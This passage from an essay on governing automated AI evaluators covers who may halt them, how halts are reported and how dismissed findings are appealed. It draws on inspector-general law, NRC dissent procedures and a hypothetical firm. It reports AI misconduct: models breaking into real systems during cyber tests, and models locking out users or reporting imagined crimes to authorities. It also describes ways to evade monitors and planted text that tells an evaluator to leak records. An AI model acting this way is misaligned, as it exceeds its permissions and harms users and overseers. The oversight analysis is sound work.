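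A more serious objection is that nobody will read the logs. A committee that meets once a month won't look through millions of entries, and an AI reader is a doubtful substitute. Those that Dai and colleagues tested overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words. But most of the routine checks need no judgment, so an ordinary program can compare roots, match the server's job count with the team's, and list registered evaluations without a report. The committee, or a person it appoints, then only has to look at the discrepancies. The program should run outside the supervisor's control and send a message even when it finds nothing, so that the committee notices if somebody switches it off.

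A discrepancy doesn't prove wrongdoing. In one of Zhao's examples, a company loses an hour of records while moving its storage, and the auditor can no longer tell whether an email was authorized. Zhao advises the auditor to leave that question open and report the lost records as a separate failure. Similarly, a registered evaluation may have no report because it crashed or because the team stopped it for leaking customer data. The committee can see from the log that the evaluation stopped, but the team still has to explain why.

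## Allowing a halt but requiring reasons

The committee can see from Northmoor's log that somebody stopped the evaluator, but stopping it is sometimes the right thing to do. An evaluator might leak customer data or send the security team too many false alarms. Some evaluators can also act on what they find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into categories) that monitors models during tests. When a model seems to be trying to escape from the test environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. A faulty classifier could end thousands of harmless tasks before anyone read the alerts. Somebody has to be able to switch such a system off, but that person could also stop an evaluator that is about to report something embarrassing.

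### Corrigibility

An AI system is corrigible if it lets the people responsible for it correct, change or stop it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong explain why this is hard. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. An evaluator that aimed only to report as many violations as possible would have this reason. Rewarding the system for shutting down doesn't easily solve the problem, because too large a reward gives it a reason to get itself switched off.

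*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) shows when a system does better by leaving the switch to a human. Suppose an evaluator wants to shut down a coding agent that it considers dangerous, and it is right 60% of the time. Each correct shutdown gains the company 10 units, and each mistaken one loses it 10. If nobody can stop the evaluator, the average gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If an engineer who knows the truth stops the evaluator whenever it is wrong, the gain rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. But if the engineer also stops it in 80% of the cases where it is right, because a shutdown would delay a product, the gain falls to 0.6 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, which is less than when nobody can stop the evaluator.

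It is safer to let the engineer halt the evaluator, and make sure somebody else learns of each halt, than to have the evaluator resist whenever it distrusts the engineer. To decide when to resist, the evaluator would have to judge people's motives, and the analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation couldn't even be relied on to describe a transcript correctly.

A corrigible evaluator has to accept being switched off, but its supervisor doesn't need the power to destroy its findings. A written finding can't block a task or spend money, so an engineer can stop the evaluator completely and leave its findings where they are. If the company keeps the unread transcripts, an evaluator can read them later. Withholding a finished report protects only the information in it and doesn't help contain a malfunctioning evaluator, and the company can still release the report when the need for secrecy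 ends. Erasing a finding is permanent, and a malfunction hardly ever requires it. Even if a finding contains a working password or attack code, the team can usually encrypt it and give the key to someone outside the team.

### When an agency may stop its inspector general

US inspectors general are officials who audit and investigate federal agencies from the inside. Like Northmoor's evaluator, they examine the organisation that supervises them. GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) describes a general rule that the head of an agency may not prevent its inspector general from starting, carrying out or completing an audit or investigation. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found seven agencies whose heads had the power to make exceptions. They included the Department of Defense, whose rules are in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization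 and Employees*, and the CIA, whose rules are in *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

| | Department of Defense | CIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order the halt | The Secretary of Defense | The Director |
| Grounds | Necessary to preserve national security interests, and only for work that needs sensitive information such as operational plans | Necessary to protect vital national security interests |
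| First notice to Congress | From the inspector general, within 30 days | From the Director, within 7 days |
| Reasons | From the Secretary, within 30 days after that notice | In the Director's notice |
| Inspector general's side | Writes the first notice | May send comments to the committees |

At Defense, Congress may wait 60 days for the reasons, but it hears of the halt from the inspector general whose work the Secretary stopped. The CIA's rule is much faster, but it relies on the Director to report his own order. As a backup, the CIA law requires the inspector general to tell the congressional intelligence committees immediately about any unresolved disagreement with the Director that affects his duties, or if he has tried every alternative and still can't get important documents. His report every six months must also certify that he had full access to relevant information, which he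 couldn't honestly do if the Director had blocked him.

Neither law sets an end date for the halt. Both also depend on an inspector general willing to object, and the president can fire inspectors general. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that President Trump has fired nearly 20.

When GAO asked the seven inspectors general's offices in 2009, they knew of only one case in which an agency head had used the power. DOJ Office of Inspector General's *The CIA-Contra-Crack Cocaine Controversy* (1998) describes it. Michael Bromwich, the Justice Department's inspector general, had investigated newspaper claims that US officials protected drug dealers linked to the Contras, a Nicaraguan rebel movement. He signed his report on December 17, 1997, and planned to publish it the next day. But the Drug Enforcement Administration had recently put one of the report's main figures back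 to work as an informant, and the report described his earlier cooperation with the government. Officials feared that publishing it would endanger him and their investigation. Bromwich replied that much of this was already public, and that withholding the report would feed suspicions of a cover-up.

The two sides argued for weeks. Attorney General Janet Reno issued the formal order on January 23, 1998, and Bromwich notified Congress the same day. She lifted the order on July 14, and he published the report unchanged on July 22. In *Statement of Attorney General Reno* (1998), she said she had promised from the start to release it without changes. Bromwich accepted that her reasons were genuine, but he thought officials had reactivated the informant without properly considering the report.

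The report still came out because Reno's order only postponed it. But it was 36 days late when Congress received formal notice. The duty to notify began with the order, so officials had nothing to report while they were still discussing the matter. GAO's count of one may therefore omit delays that never became formal, which an automated evaluator's supervisor could easily create. At Northmoor, the notice period should start when the evaluator stops or a report misses its due date, even if no one has called it a halt.

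### The 2019 whistleblower complaint

In August 2019, an intelligence employee filed a complaint about a phone call in which President Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate. The law gave the intelligence community's inspector general 14 days to decide whether a complaint was credible and amounted to an "urgent concern". The Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, then had seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of Congress.

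Michael Atkinson, the inspector general, received the complaint on August 12, judged it credible and urgent, and sent it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire, on August 26. Maguire should have forwarded it by September 2. Instead he withheld it and consulted the White House and the Justice Department, whose lawyers argued that the complaint wasn't legally an urgent concern because it didn't involve an intelligence activity under his authority.

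On September 9, Atkinson wrote to the committees that the complaint existed and that Maguire had not forwarded it, but he didn't reveal its contents. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House committee, issued a subpoena four days later and made the dispute public. The press began to report what the complaint was about, and the Senate voted unanimously for its release. The committees received it on September 25, which was 23 days after the deadline, and the public could read a lightly redacted version the next day.

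Atkinson's letter defeated the suppression because he could send it without Maguire's permission and it contained no secrets that Maguire could use as a reason to stop it. The whistleblower had earlier given a committee aide a vague account of the concerns, but Atkinson's letter was official notice that a specific document existed and was overdue. The letter alone didn't release the complaint. Schiff had the legal power to demand it and wanted to use that power, the missed deadline gave him a clear breach to point to, and press coverage made further delay harder. The complaint also still existed and could be handed over.

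### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

A later complaint took much longer to reach Congress. On May 21, 2025, an intelligence employee filed a complaint alleging that, for political reasons, somebody had restricted a highly classified report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. Associated Press' *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* (2026) reports that the first allegation concerned Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. The complaint reached congressional leaders on February 2, 2026, 257 days after the employee filed it.

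The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, met her 14-day deadline. According to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*, she decided the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but couldn't tell whether they were credible. Three days later, after seeing new evidence, she found the first allegation not credible. The employee could still take the complaint to Congress, but first needed Gabbard's instructions on how to do so securely, and the law set no deadline for giving them. In Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), the complainant's lawyers acknowledged that Gabbard's office might be "technically correct" about this, but argued that no reasonable person would think it had unlimited time.

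The inspector general's office asked for the instructions at least once a month from June. The lawyers also asked in November and copied both intelligence committees. Gabbard approved the handover on January 30, shortly before the first press reports. Her office denied withholding the complaint and blamed the delay on its many classified details and a government shutdown. According to the new inspector general, Christopher Fox, Gabbard said in December that nobody had told her the matter was waiting for her approval. Fox would probably not have called the complaint urgent, but he respected his predecessor's decision and sent it on (PBS, *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*).

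The handover was also incomplete. *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, reproduces a letter in which two senior Democrats complained that the text was heavily redacted and that the complainant still had no instructions. Gabbard's office had refused to show them the underlying intelligence report, citing executive privilege, a president's right to keep certain communications from Congress.

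The complaint may have been unfounded, and some of the reasons for the delay were probably real. But Congress knew about the complaint for months before receiving it, so knowing that it existed was not enough to obtain it promptly. Nobody could name a day in 2025 on which Gabbard's instructions became late, whereas Maguire was in breach on the eighth day in 2019. Those pressing for the documents in 2025 also had less power than Schiff, who could issue a subpoena as chairman. Warner and Himes were in the minority on their committees, and the House committee's Republican chairman agreed that the complaint wasn't credible. A recipient needs a deadline for every step that can hold up a report, and the power and will to enforce it.

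### Anthropic's halt of July 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic had a clear safety reason for halting tests in which its Claude models try to break into simulated computer systems. It did not halt a human inspector or an automated evaluator. Irregular, an outside company, ran the environment for some of the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic's prompt told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. In six test runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations.

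Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It found signs of the problem and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. It told the public on July 30, seven days after the halt, which would just have met the CIA's deadline. A fuller account followed 39 days after the halt, on August 31. That is longer than Defense allows for a first notice, but within the 60 days it allows for giving reasons.

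These deadlines don't bind Anthropic, and its audience was the public rather than a committee that could demand documents. The July announcement was also easy to miss because it was only part of one sentence in a long post about the break-ins. When the August post described the pauses in more detail, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported them as news. A short, separate notice of the halt would have been harder to overlook.

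In other respects Anthropic handled the halt well. It stopped the tests but kept the records, and it found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 past runs. Outsiders can check the reason for the halt because Irregular and the affected organisations have their own evidence, and Anthropic is planning an independent review with METR. The August post also describes the conditions for restarting, including better-sealed test environments and monitors that can end a run.

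But Anthropic didn't give the date external tests resumed or say how long the "brief" pause in its own tests lasted. The July post says Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations, while the August post mentions only pre-release ones. Readers therefore can't tell which models missed which tests, or for how long. A good reason for a halt doesn't replace the missing evidence, so a notice also has to say what evidence the recipient won't get.

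### A procedure for Northmoor

Northmoor's committee could adopt the following rules for its automated evaluator.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who can order a halt? | Any engineer on duty, for up to 24 hours. A longer halt needs the signature of a senior executive who isn't responsible for the products under evaluation. |
| What must the company keep? | All findings so far, the exact version of the evaluator, and every transcript that the agents produce during the halt |
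| Who hears of it, and when? | The whole safety committee, within an hour, through an automatic message |
| When are the reasons due? | Within three days, in a signed statement that also lists what the evaluator didn't read |
| What happens to finished reports? | They go to the committee on the usual day. One cleared member receives any part that the team considers too sensitive for the others. |
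| When does the halt lapse? | After seven days, unless the committee votes to extend it |
| What happens to releases? | A product waits until an evaluator has read the missing transcripts about it and somebody has checked the flags. |

Under the inspector general laws, only the head of the agency can order a halt, which makes one prominent person answerable. Northmoor can't copy that rule for emergencies, because an evaluator that is leaking data could do a lot of damage before anyone reaches the chief executive. The engineer should be able to stop it without first asking anyone or giving a reason.

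But an emergency is no reason to delay the first notice, which needs to state only which evaluator stopped, when, and who stopped it. Atkinson was able to tell Congress that a complaint existed without revealing classified information, and few companies have secrets as sensitive. An automated evaluator can't write its own letter as he did, but a separate program can check for a signal from it every few minutes and notify the committee when the signals stop. If another department or an outside company runs that program, the team can't prevent the notice by switching off the evaluator.

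The three-day limit for giving reasons is shorter than the CIA's seven days because Northmoor reports weekly and may release a product on any Friday. With a 60-day limit, the committee could miss eight reports before it learned the reason for a halt.

Northmoor's permission to run its agents without an evaluator lapses after seven days, but a broken evaluator shouldn't switch back on just because the time limit has ended. By the eighth day, the company has to repair the evaluator, replace it or pause the agents, unless the committee agrees to wait. If the company uses a replacement, it should run both versions on some old transcripts once that is safe. Otherwise, it could use the emergency to install a more lenient evaluator.

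### How a supervisor might abuse the procedure

Suppose the security team expects bad findings about a product due out on Friday. On Thursday it claims that the evaluator is leaking data and stops it for a day. About 1,430 of the week's 10,000 transcripts pile up. The team restarts the evaluator, which reads the backlog and raises about 20 flags, assuming the same rate as in the first Northmoor example. Checking them takes about five hours. The false emergency has delayed the team's own product, and the committee still gets the findings and can check the log for signs of the supposed leak.

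The same rule puts pressure on honest engineers. An engineer who sees a real leak on Thursday knows that stopping the evaluator may delay Friday's release and anger colleagues. The company should therefore never punish an engineer for a halt made in good faith, even if it turns out to have been unnecessary. The committee could also ask for the delayed product's transcripts to come first in the queue. Dropping the rule about releases would relieve the remaining pressure, but the team could then time a halt to hide findings until the product was out.

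If the 24-hour limit restarts with each halt, a dishonest team could stop the evaluator for 23 hours, run it for one, and stop it again. The evaluator would work only 4% of the time, and no halt would reach the limit. The limit should therefore apply to the total halted time over any 30 days. Once an engineer's halts add up to 24 hours, about 3% of that period, the next one needs an executive's signature on the same day. Engineers must still be able to halt the evaluator before getting the signature, because an emergency can happen after the allowance is used up.

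The team might also slow the evaluator down, or cut its list of folders until it reads almost nothing, without calling it a halt. In the Hugging Face investigation, how fast the analysis agents could work depended on a limit that OpenAI set. The rules should define a halt by its effect, so that the notice goes out whenever the evaluator reads less than, say, 95% of the day's transcripts, whatever the cause. The day's total should come from the model server's count of jobs, not from the team.

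Finally, the committee may receive every notice and do nothing. Its members may want the product released as much as the team does, and unlike Congress, a company's board usually has no opposition party. They may also have too many notices to read. If the evaluator crashes for ten minutes twice a week, the committee will get about 100 notices a year and soon stop opening them. Brief crashes can go into the weekly disclosure form instead, as long as they count towards the monthly total and an evaluator reads the missed transcripts afterwards.

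Extending a halt should require a committee vote, with each member's name in the minutes. If the committee hasn't voted by the seventh day, the company loses its permission to run the agents unevaluated, and the notice goes to the full board. After another week without a decision, the notice goes to an outside assessor whom the company named in advance. These rules won't stop a board that is determined to protect a release, so someone outside the company also needs the power to hear a challenge to the halt.

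## Giving a suppressed finding an appeal

An outsider can hear a challenge only if somebody brings one. Bringing one is fairly easy after a halt, because the committee receives a notice, but much harder for a single finding. When Northmoor's security team filed ten real findings with the false alarms, nobody outside the team knew there was anything to challenge.

A working appeal needs a decision that someone can challenge, a person entitled to challenge it, a record, a reviewer who didn't make the decision, a deadline and a remedy. Northmoor has almost none of these by default. When an engineer marks a flag as a false alarm, a reviewer can examine that decision only if the software stores the engineer's name and reason. If the team never gave the evaluator the transcript, there is no finding to appeal. The evaluator has no right to object, and only the people who dismissed the flag can reconsider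 it. They have no deadline for doing so. Nobody has decided whether a successful challenge would put the finding back in the report, delay a product or have no practical effect.

Human evaluators have had similar trouble. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, describes outside researchers who test AI models after release. Companies could suspend these researchers' accounts for breaking the terms of service, and the researchers often had no formal way to get a justification or to appeal.

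### Differing professional opinions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, gives its staff an unusually complete appeal. An employee who disagrees with an adopted technical, legal or policy position can file a "differing professional opinion". A separate "non-concurrence" process covers positions still in draft. The employee normally has to try informal discussion first. The formal process then follows the stages below, with target times from the agency's directive (NRC, 2023).

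| Stage | What happens | Target, in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A programme manager checks whether the opinion qualifies | 10 |
| Rapid resolution | The manager tries to get the two sides to agree | 10 |
| Choice of panel | The agency appoints experts, normally three | 10 |
| Panel report | The panel investigates and makes recommendations | 75 |
| Decision | A senior manager decides and gives written reasons | 30 |
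| Appeal | The agency's top manager, or the Commission itself, decides again | 77 |

The first five stages add up to 135 business days, or about six months. The employee has another 15 business days to appeal.

Several of the rules protect the employee. The employee can nominate panel members, and the panel should normally include one of the nominees. No member should have authority over the employee, and as far as possible none should have helped to form the disputed position. The panel and the employee agree on a written summary of the issues before the review begins, which makes it harder for the panel to substitute an easier question. The panel also has to ignore the employee's qualifications and possible motives. Northmoor could apply that last rule to its evaluator by having reviewers judge a dismissed flag by what is in the transcript, even if the evaluator is usually wrong.

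But the panel only advises. The head of the office that issued the disputed document normally makes the decision, so the first separate decision-maker is whoever hears the appeal. According to NRC (2002) slides, a special review panel had recommended adding that appeal stage. Contractors can file an opinion but can't appeal. Filing an opinion doesn't excuse anyone from carrying out the decision they object to, although managers can act at once if public safety seems to be in immediate danger.

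Because the timetable is slow, an appeal could succeed too late to change the decision. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, describes a dispute about the Palo Verde nuclear plant, where an emergency diesel generator exploded during a test. The plant's licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days without the generator. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, and NRC staff filed differing opinions against the agency's approval. A six-month process would have ended well after the 62 days were over.

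Few employees have used the process. The NRC (2014) counted 28 opinions since 2004 and 24 decisions, in an agency that makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year. The count doesn't show how many of those decisions favoured the employee. *Obstruction of Injustice*, a commentary from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, describes two panels that agreed with the dissenter. One upheld a complaint that the agency had improperly dismissed safety concerns. The other upheld a complaint that the agency had punished a plant for things that broke no rule, which shows that an appeal can also correct an evaluator that is too harsh.

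The NRC also asked the 12 people who had filed opinions and still worked at the agency what they thought of the process. All nine who replied said management had heard their views, and eight considered the panel independent and impartial. The survey did not include anyone who had left because of the experience.

A later internal study gave a much worse picture. The version in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) reports that many employees who had used the two processes believed they had suffered for it, for example through lower performance ratings or exclusion from work. In a 2015 survey of all staff, about a third thought using either process harmed a career, and about half didn't know. About 15% said they would not use the processes, and 82% of that group cited fear of negative consequences as the reason. These are perceptions, and the study did not establish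 that reprisals were common. It found only about five formal reports of reprisal in three years, but no office tracked them centrally, and employees who fear reprisal may also be afraid to report it.

The NRC had a good reason to black out the detailed answers, because so few people had filed opinions that readers might identify them, but the redaction also happened to remove the most damaging numbers. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported on an unredacted version, in which everyone who answered the 2016 survey about differing professional opinions felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. The group was small, and the redacted study kept the general conclusion, but its readers could not have known that the answers were unanimous.

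In March 2026 the NRC sharply reduced its target time for deciding a differing professional opinion, to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). A new screening tool ranks each dispute by its importance for safety, and the staff who handle it work on nothing else until they finish. Congress had asked for effort in proportion to safety significance, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) made a similar recommendation. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said that many past disputes had not mattered much for safety and that thoroughness would not suffer. The evidence on thoroughness is thin so far, because the agency had tried the new method on only two cases, both non-concurrences, which took 7.5 business days on average.

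Whoever ranks the disputes now has a good deal of power over them. Under the 2023 directive, employees rate the urgency, safety significance and complexity of their own disputes when they file. Northmoor should likewise keep the evaluator's original severity rating, so that the team can't keep an appeal from being heard by calling the finding minor.

### Transluce's route to the board

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI gives human assessors a shorter appeal route. A disagreement about access, redactions or other conditions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, and can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, Transluce can take its concerns directly to the committee, so an executive can't block the appeal by failing to forward it.

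The two procedures have opposite strengths. The NRC's procedure has a panel, written reasons and target dates, but all its decision-makers belong to the agency, and the first to rule on an appeal runs the office being challenged. OpenAI's executives are in much the same position, but the committee is supposed to be independent of them and will receive the unredacted findings, so it can compare a disputed redaction with the original text.

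Transluce's published terms set no deadline for an answer and leave open whether the committee can order OpenAI to hand anything over. The pilot lasts six weeks, or about 30 business days. Even the NRC's new target of up to 21 business days would use up most of that time, and the old target was about four times as long as the pilot. An answer to a dispute about access to transcripts would need to come within two or three days to be of much use.

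Both procedures also depend on someone who knows about the decision and is willing to object. The NRC further requires a position recorded in a signed and dated official document, whereas Northmoor's team can leave out a folder of transcripts without signing anything.

### Why courts rarely review inaction

American courts face a similar difficulty when someone complains that a government agency did nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs not approved for executions. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

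The Court reasoned that an agency can't pursue every violation, so it has to weigh the strength of each case, its chance of success and the best use of its staff, and that judges are badly placed to redo that calculation. An agency that refuses to act also usually isn't using force against anyone's liberty or property. When it does act, the action gives the court something definite to examine. Congress can overcome the presumption against review by writing guidelines that the agency must follow, and the Court left open whether judges could step in if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it abandoned its legal duties.

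In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), an environmental group argued that the Bureau of Land Management had failed to protect certain areas from off-road vehicles. The law required the bureau to keep those areas fit for preservation as wilderness. A federal statute lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, but the Supreme Court held that this covers only discrete actions that the law requires. The bureau had to achieve a result but could choose how, so the court could not take over the general management of the land.

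These rules apply to courts reviewing federal agencies, not to a private company like Northmoor, but the reasoning carries over because most quiet narrowing looks like inaction. The security team suppresses a finding by leaving a folder unread, sampling 5% of the transcripts or deciding that a flag isn't worth 15 minutes, rather than by issuing an order. If anyone complains, the team can answer that its staff have limited time and that it put the most important work first. The Court declined to second-guess that kind of judgement in *Heckler*, and a board committee will often be just as reluctant. Northmoor's committee also receives nothing from the team, not even a refusal like the one the FDA gave the prisoners.

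The *Norton* test suggests how to write a rule that a reviewer can enforce. "The team shall monitor its agents adequately" sets only a goal. "Within two working days, the team shall either send the committee each flag rated 4 or 5, or sign a reason for dismissing it" requires a discrete action. If the team does neither, the reviewer can see the breach without judging how the team should allocate its time. The signature also turns a silent omission into a decision that someone can challenge. This rule covers only flags that the evaluator has raised, so missing transcripts need a separate rule, such as a duty to account for every job on the model server.

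### Who could appeal for a machine

Northmoor could appoint a person to appeal on the evaluator's behalf. The NRC's directive has a similar role for employees who don't want to be named, in which a manager submits the unsigned opinion and carries questions and answers between the employee and the panel. Northmoor's advocate could ask the evaluator which lines of a transcript support a finding, and drop the finding if there are none. Unlike the automated evaluator, the advocate has a career to lose, and the NRC's surveys suggest that a formal ban on reprisals won't remove the fear of them.

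An affected party has a stronger motive to appeal. If an agent read a customer's records without permission, the customer would want someone to take the finding seriously. But the customer can't challenge the dismissal of a finding it doesn't know about, and telling customers about every dismissed flag would alarm them with mostly false accusations. Affected people inside the company are easier to involve. If a flag concerns an agent's use of a password from another team's file, software can prompt the file's owner to say whether the agent had permission to use the password. The owner may need only a minute to answer, and can appeal if the security team ignores the answer.

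With an automatic trigger, an appeal doesn't depend on anyone being motivated to file it. For example, every dismissed flag that the evaluator rated 4 or 5 could go to a reviewer. The team could still prevent appeals by rewording the scoring criteria so that fewer flags reach 4. The reviewer therefore also needs the record of changes to the criteria, and should look further if high ratings suddenly become less common.

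The evaluator could also object through a channel the company has approved. After the team dismisses a flag, the evaluator would read the team's reason and state whether it still considers the finding real. This takes seconds and might catch a reason that doesn't fit the transcript. However, an evaluator that was wrong about 200 of its 240 flags may well defend many of the wrong ones. A limit of, say, ten objections a week would force it to pick its strongest cases. The evaluator may also concede too easily, as the reviewing agent in the Hugging Face investigation did, or the supervisor could instruct it never to object.

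A model could help hear appeals as well as bring them. Törnberg recommends independent appeals against AI evaluators' decisions, but warns that appeals may reproduce existing biases unless they are genuinely independent. He suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. He also suggests recording each reviewer's judgement before that reviewer sees the others'. At Northmoor, a model from another developer could rate the transcript before reading the team's reason for dismissing the flag.

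The trigger is probably the best starting point for Northmoor because it works even when nobody knows to object or dares to. The advocate can then argue the cases the trigger escalates and use the evaluator's own objections to help find others.

### What developers let their models report

An evaluator that objects to its supervisor's decision has to stay within the rules its developer trained it to follow. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, lets Claude object internally by raising concerns in the conversation, proposing alternatives, asking for further authorisation or declining to take part. Claude may also report a type of concern through a designated channel if someone with the authority to do so has given it one. The constitution also asks Claude to report dangerous behaviour by other AI systems to the people it works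 for, and to show no special leniency when it evaluates copies of itself.

Anthropic accepts that reporting to outsiders without permission could in principle be right in a case of severe human misconduct, once the model has exhausted other options. But for now it asks Claude to rule this out almost entirely, because it thinks that Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for dealing with such reports.

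OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, reached a similar position in a different way. The versions from late 2025 forbid a model to adopt goals beyond those that its instructions and the Spec give it. The forbidden goals include acting as an enforcer of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. Neither document prevents a company from giving an evaluator a channel to an appeal reviewer, but under both, people have to grant the permission.

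Experiments in 2025 showed why the developers were cautious. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model discovered serious wrongdoing by its users. When it had powerful tools and instructions to take initiative, it sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the media and the police. In one test it tried to report falsified clinical trial data to the FDA. Anthropic warned that such actions could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

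In other tests, models did try to report wrongdoing that had not occurred. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed it had closed the business, and when the usual $2 daily fee continued, it tried to report a financial cybercrime to the FBI. Later that year, Anthropic tested many models with Petri, a tool that uses one AI system to audit another. Some tried to report companies for conduct that was explicitly harmless in the scenario, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggested that the models might be responding more to the familiar pattern of a whistleblower story than to actual harm.

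The rate of reporting also depends heavily on the set-up. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues staged misconduct in front of AI agents and found that reporting rates differed widely between model families. A prompt that encouraged the agent to act morally raised the rate substantially. More complex tasks lowered it, as did extra tools and a detailed workflow that gave the agent other obvious things to do. A supervisor could therefore make an evaluator less likely to report a problem without forbidding reports.

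These models were doing other work and decided on their own to report, whereas reporting is an automated evaluator's job. Newer models may also behave differently. The experiments are more relevant to choosing who receives the reports, because a model that can mistake a routine fee for a crime shouldn't decide on its own when to call the police.

### Should an evaluator have an outside channel?

An internal appeal can fail if everyone who hears it wants the product released. The NRC's directive leaves employees free to take safety concerns to the agency's inspector general, to a separate federal office that protects whistleblowers, or to Congress, whether or not they file a differing opinion. An outside channel can also improve the internal one, because a manager who knows that an unanswered complaint may reach a regulator has a reason to answer it. Supporters of a channel for AI evaluators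 can add that the evaluator may be the only one to have read all the evidence.

The number of false alarms is a strong argument on the other side. If Northmoor's evaluator sent every flag at the low threshold to a regulator, about 200 of the 240 reports each week would be wrong, or more than 10,000 a year. The regulator would soon stop reading the reports, some of which would name innocent people. The channel would also be a security risk, because someone could plant text in a file that an agent reads, telling the evaluator to send confidential records out of the company. A cautious company might respond by showing its evaluator less, which would narrow the evaluation further. Finally, the evaluator has no information about what happened outside the transcript. The company's lawyers may already have reported the matter, or the whole incident may be a planted test.

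Most of these problems arise because the evaluator chooses what to send, when and to whom. Northmoor could set all three by a fixed rule. If the internal reviewer upheld a finding rated 4 or 5, and the team neither restored it to the report nor appealed to the board within five working days, software outside the team's control would notify the outside assessor who also hears about unresolved halts. The notice would contain only the finding's number, date and rating. The assessor could ask for the rest, under a duty of confidentiality, and would know which finding was missing if the company refused.

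This channel would carry few false alarms, because a person has already upheld each finding. An attacker also could not use planted text to send customer records out through it. It wouldn't help if the internal reviewer wrongly sided with the team, so the assessor should also be able to reread a few of the appeals the reviewer rejected. This outside channel is narrower than the one a human whistleblower has, but a broader one would probably do more harm than good until models raise far fewer false alarms.

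### The appeal load at Northmoor

An honest team at Northmoor would dismiss 200 of the 240 weekly flags, or about 10,000 a year. The NRC handles around ten disputes a year through both of its processes, according to Nuclear News. Northmoor can't give every dismissed flag a panel of three experts, so it needs a quick first review to pick out the few worth arguing about.

Suppose the team again hides ten real findings among the false alarms, which makes 210 dismissed flags, and each flag takes 15 minutes to reread. The evaluator rated 24 of the 210 at 4 or 5, including six of the hidden findings. If the reviewer always recognises a real finding, the options compare as follows.

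| Method | Flags reread | Hours a week | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 210 | 52.5 | All ten |
| Random sample | 20 | 5 | A 64% chance of at least one |
| Severity trigger | 24 | 6 | The six with high ratings |
| Trigger, plus a sample of 20 from the rest | 44 | 11 | The six, and a 37% chance of at least one of the other four |

Full review takes more than one person's working week and mostly repeats what the security team has already done. It might be worth doing for a few weeks after the committee catches the team hiding something, or just before an important release.

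Random sampling takes little effort, and the team can't predict which flags the reviewer will choose. If the team hides ten findings every week, the samples have about a 98% chance of catching at least one within four weeks. But if the team hides only one serious finding, the reviewer has only about a 10% chance of drawing it. False alarms dilute the sample, so a team could lower its chance of being caught by making the evaluator raise more of them. When the evaluator raised only 140 flags, a sample of the same size had an 88% chance of including at least one of the ten hidden findings.

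The severity trigger finds the most important cases for almost the same effort, as long as the ratings are honest. If the team rewords the criteria so that nothing reaches 4, the trigger finds nothing. The sample then draws from all 210 flags and still has its 64% chance. Northmoor should use both, at 11 hours a week in this example. In a week with honest ratings, the reviewer would reread the 18 false alarms with high ratings and 20 others, which takes nine and a half hours.

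Only disagreements would go further. The reviewer would show the team the finding and give it one working day to reply. A member of the safety committee, with the advocate's help if the matter is technical, would then decide before the weekly report goes out. Several findings about the same product could form one case. If the appeal succeeds, the finding returns to the report in the evaluator's original wording, with the team's objection beside it, and the product is on hold until the committee has considered the finding. If the appeal fails, the committee member signs a short explanation and the finding stays in the log, so a later reviewer can reopen the case if similar flags appear.

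## Who appoints, pays and dismisses the reviewer

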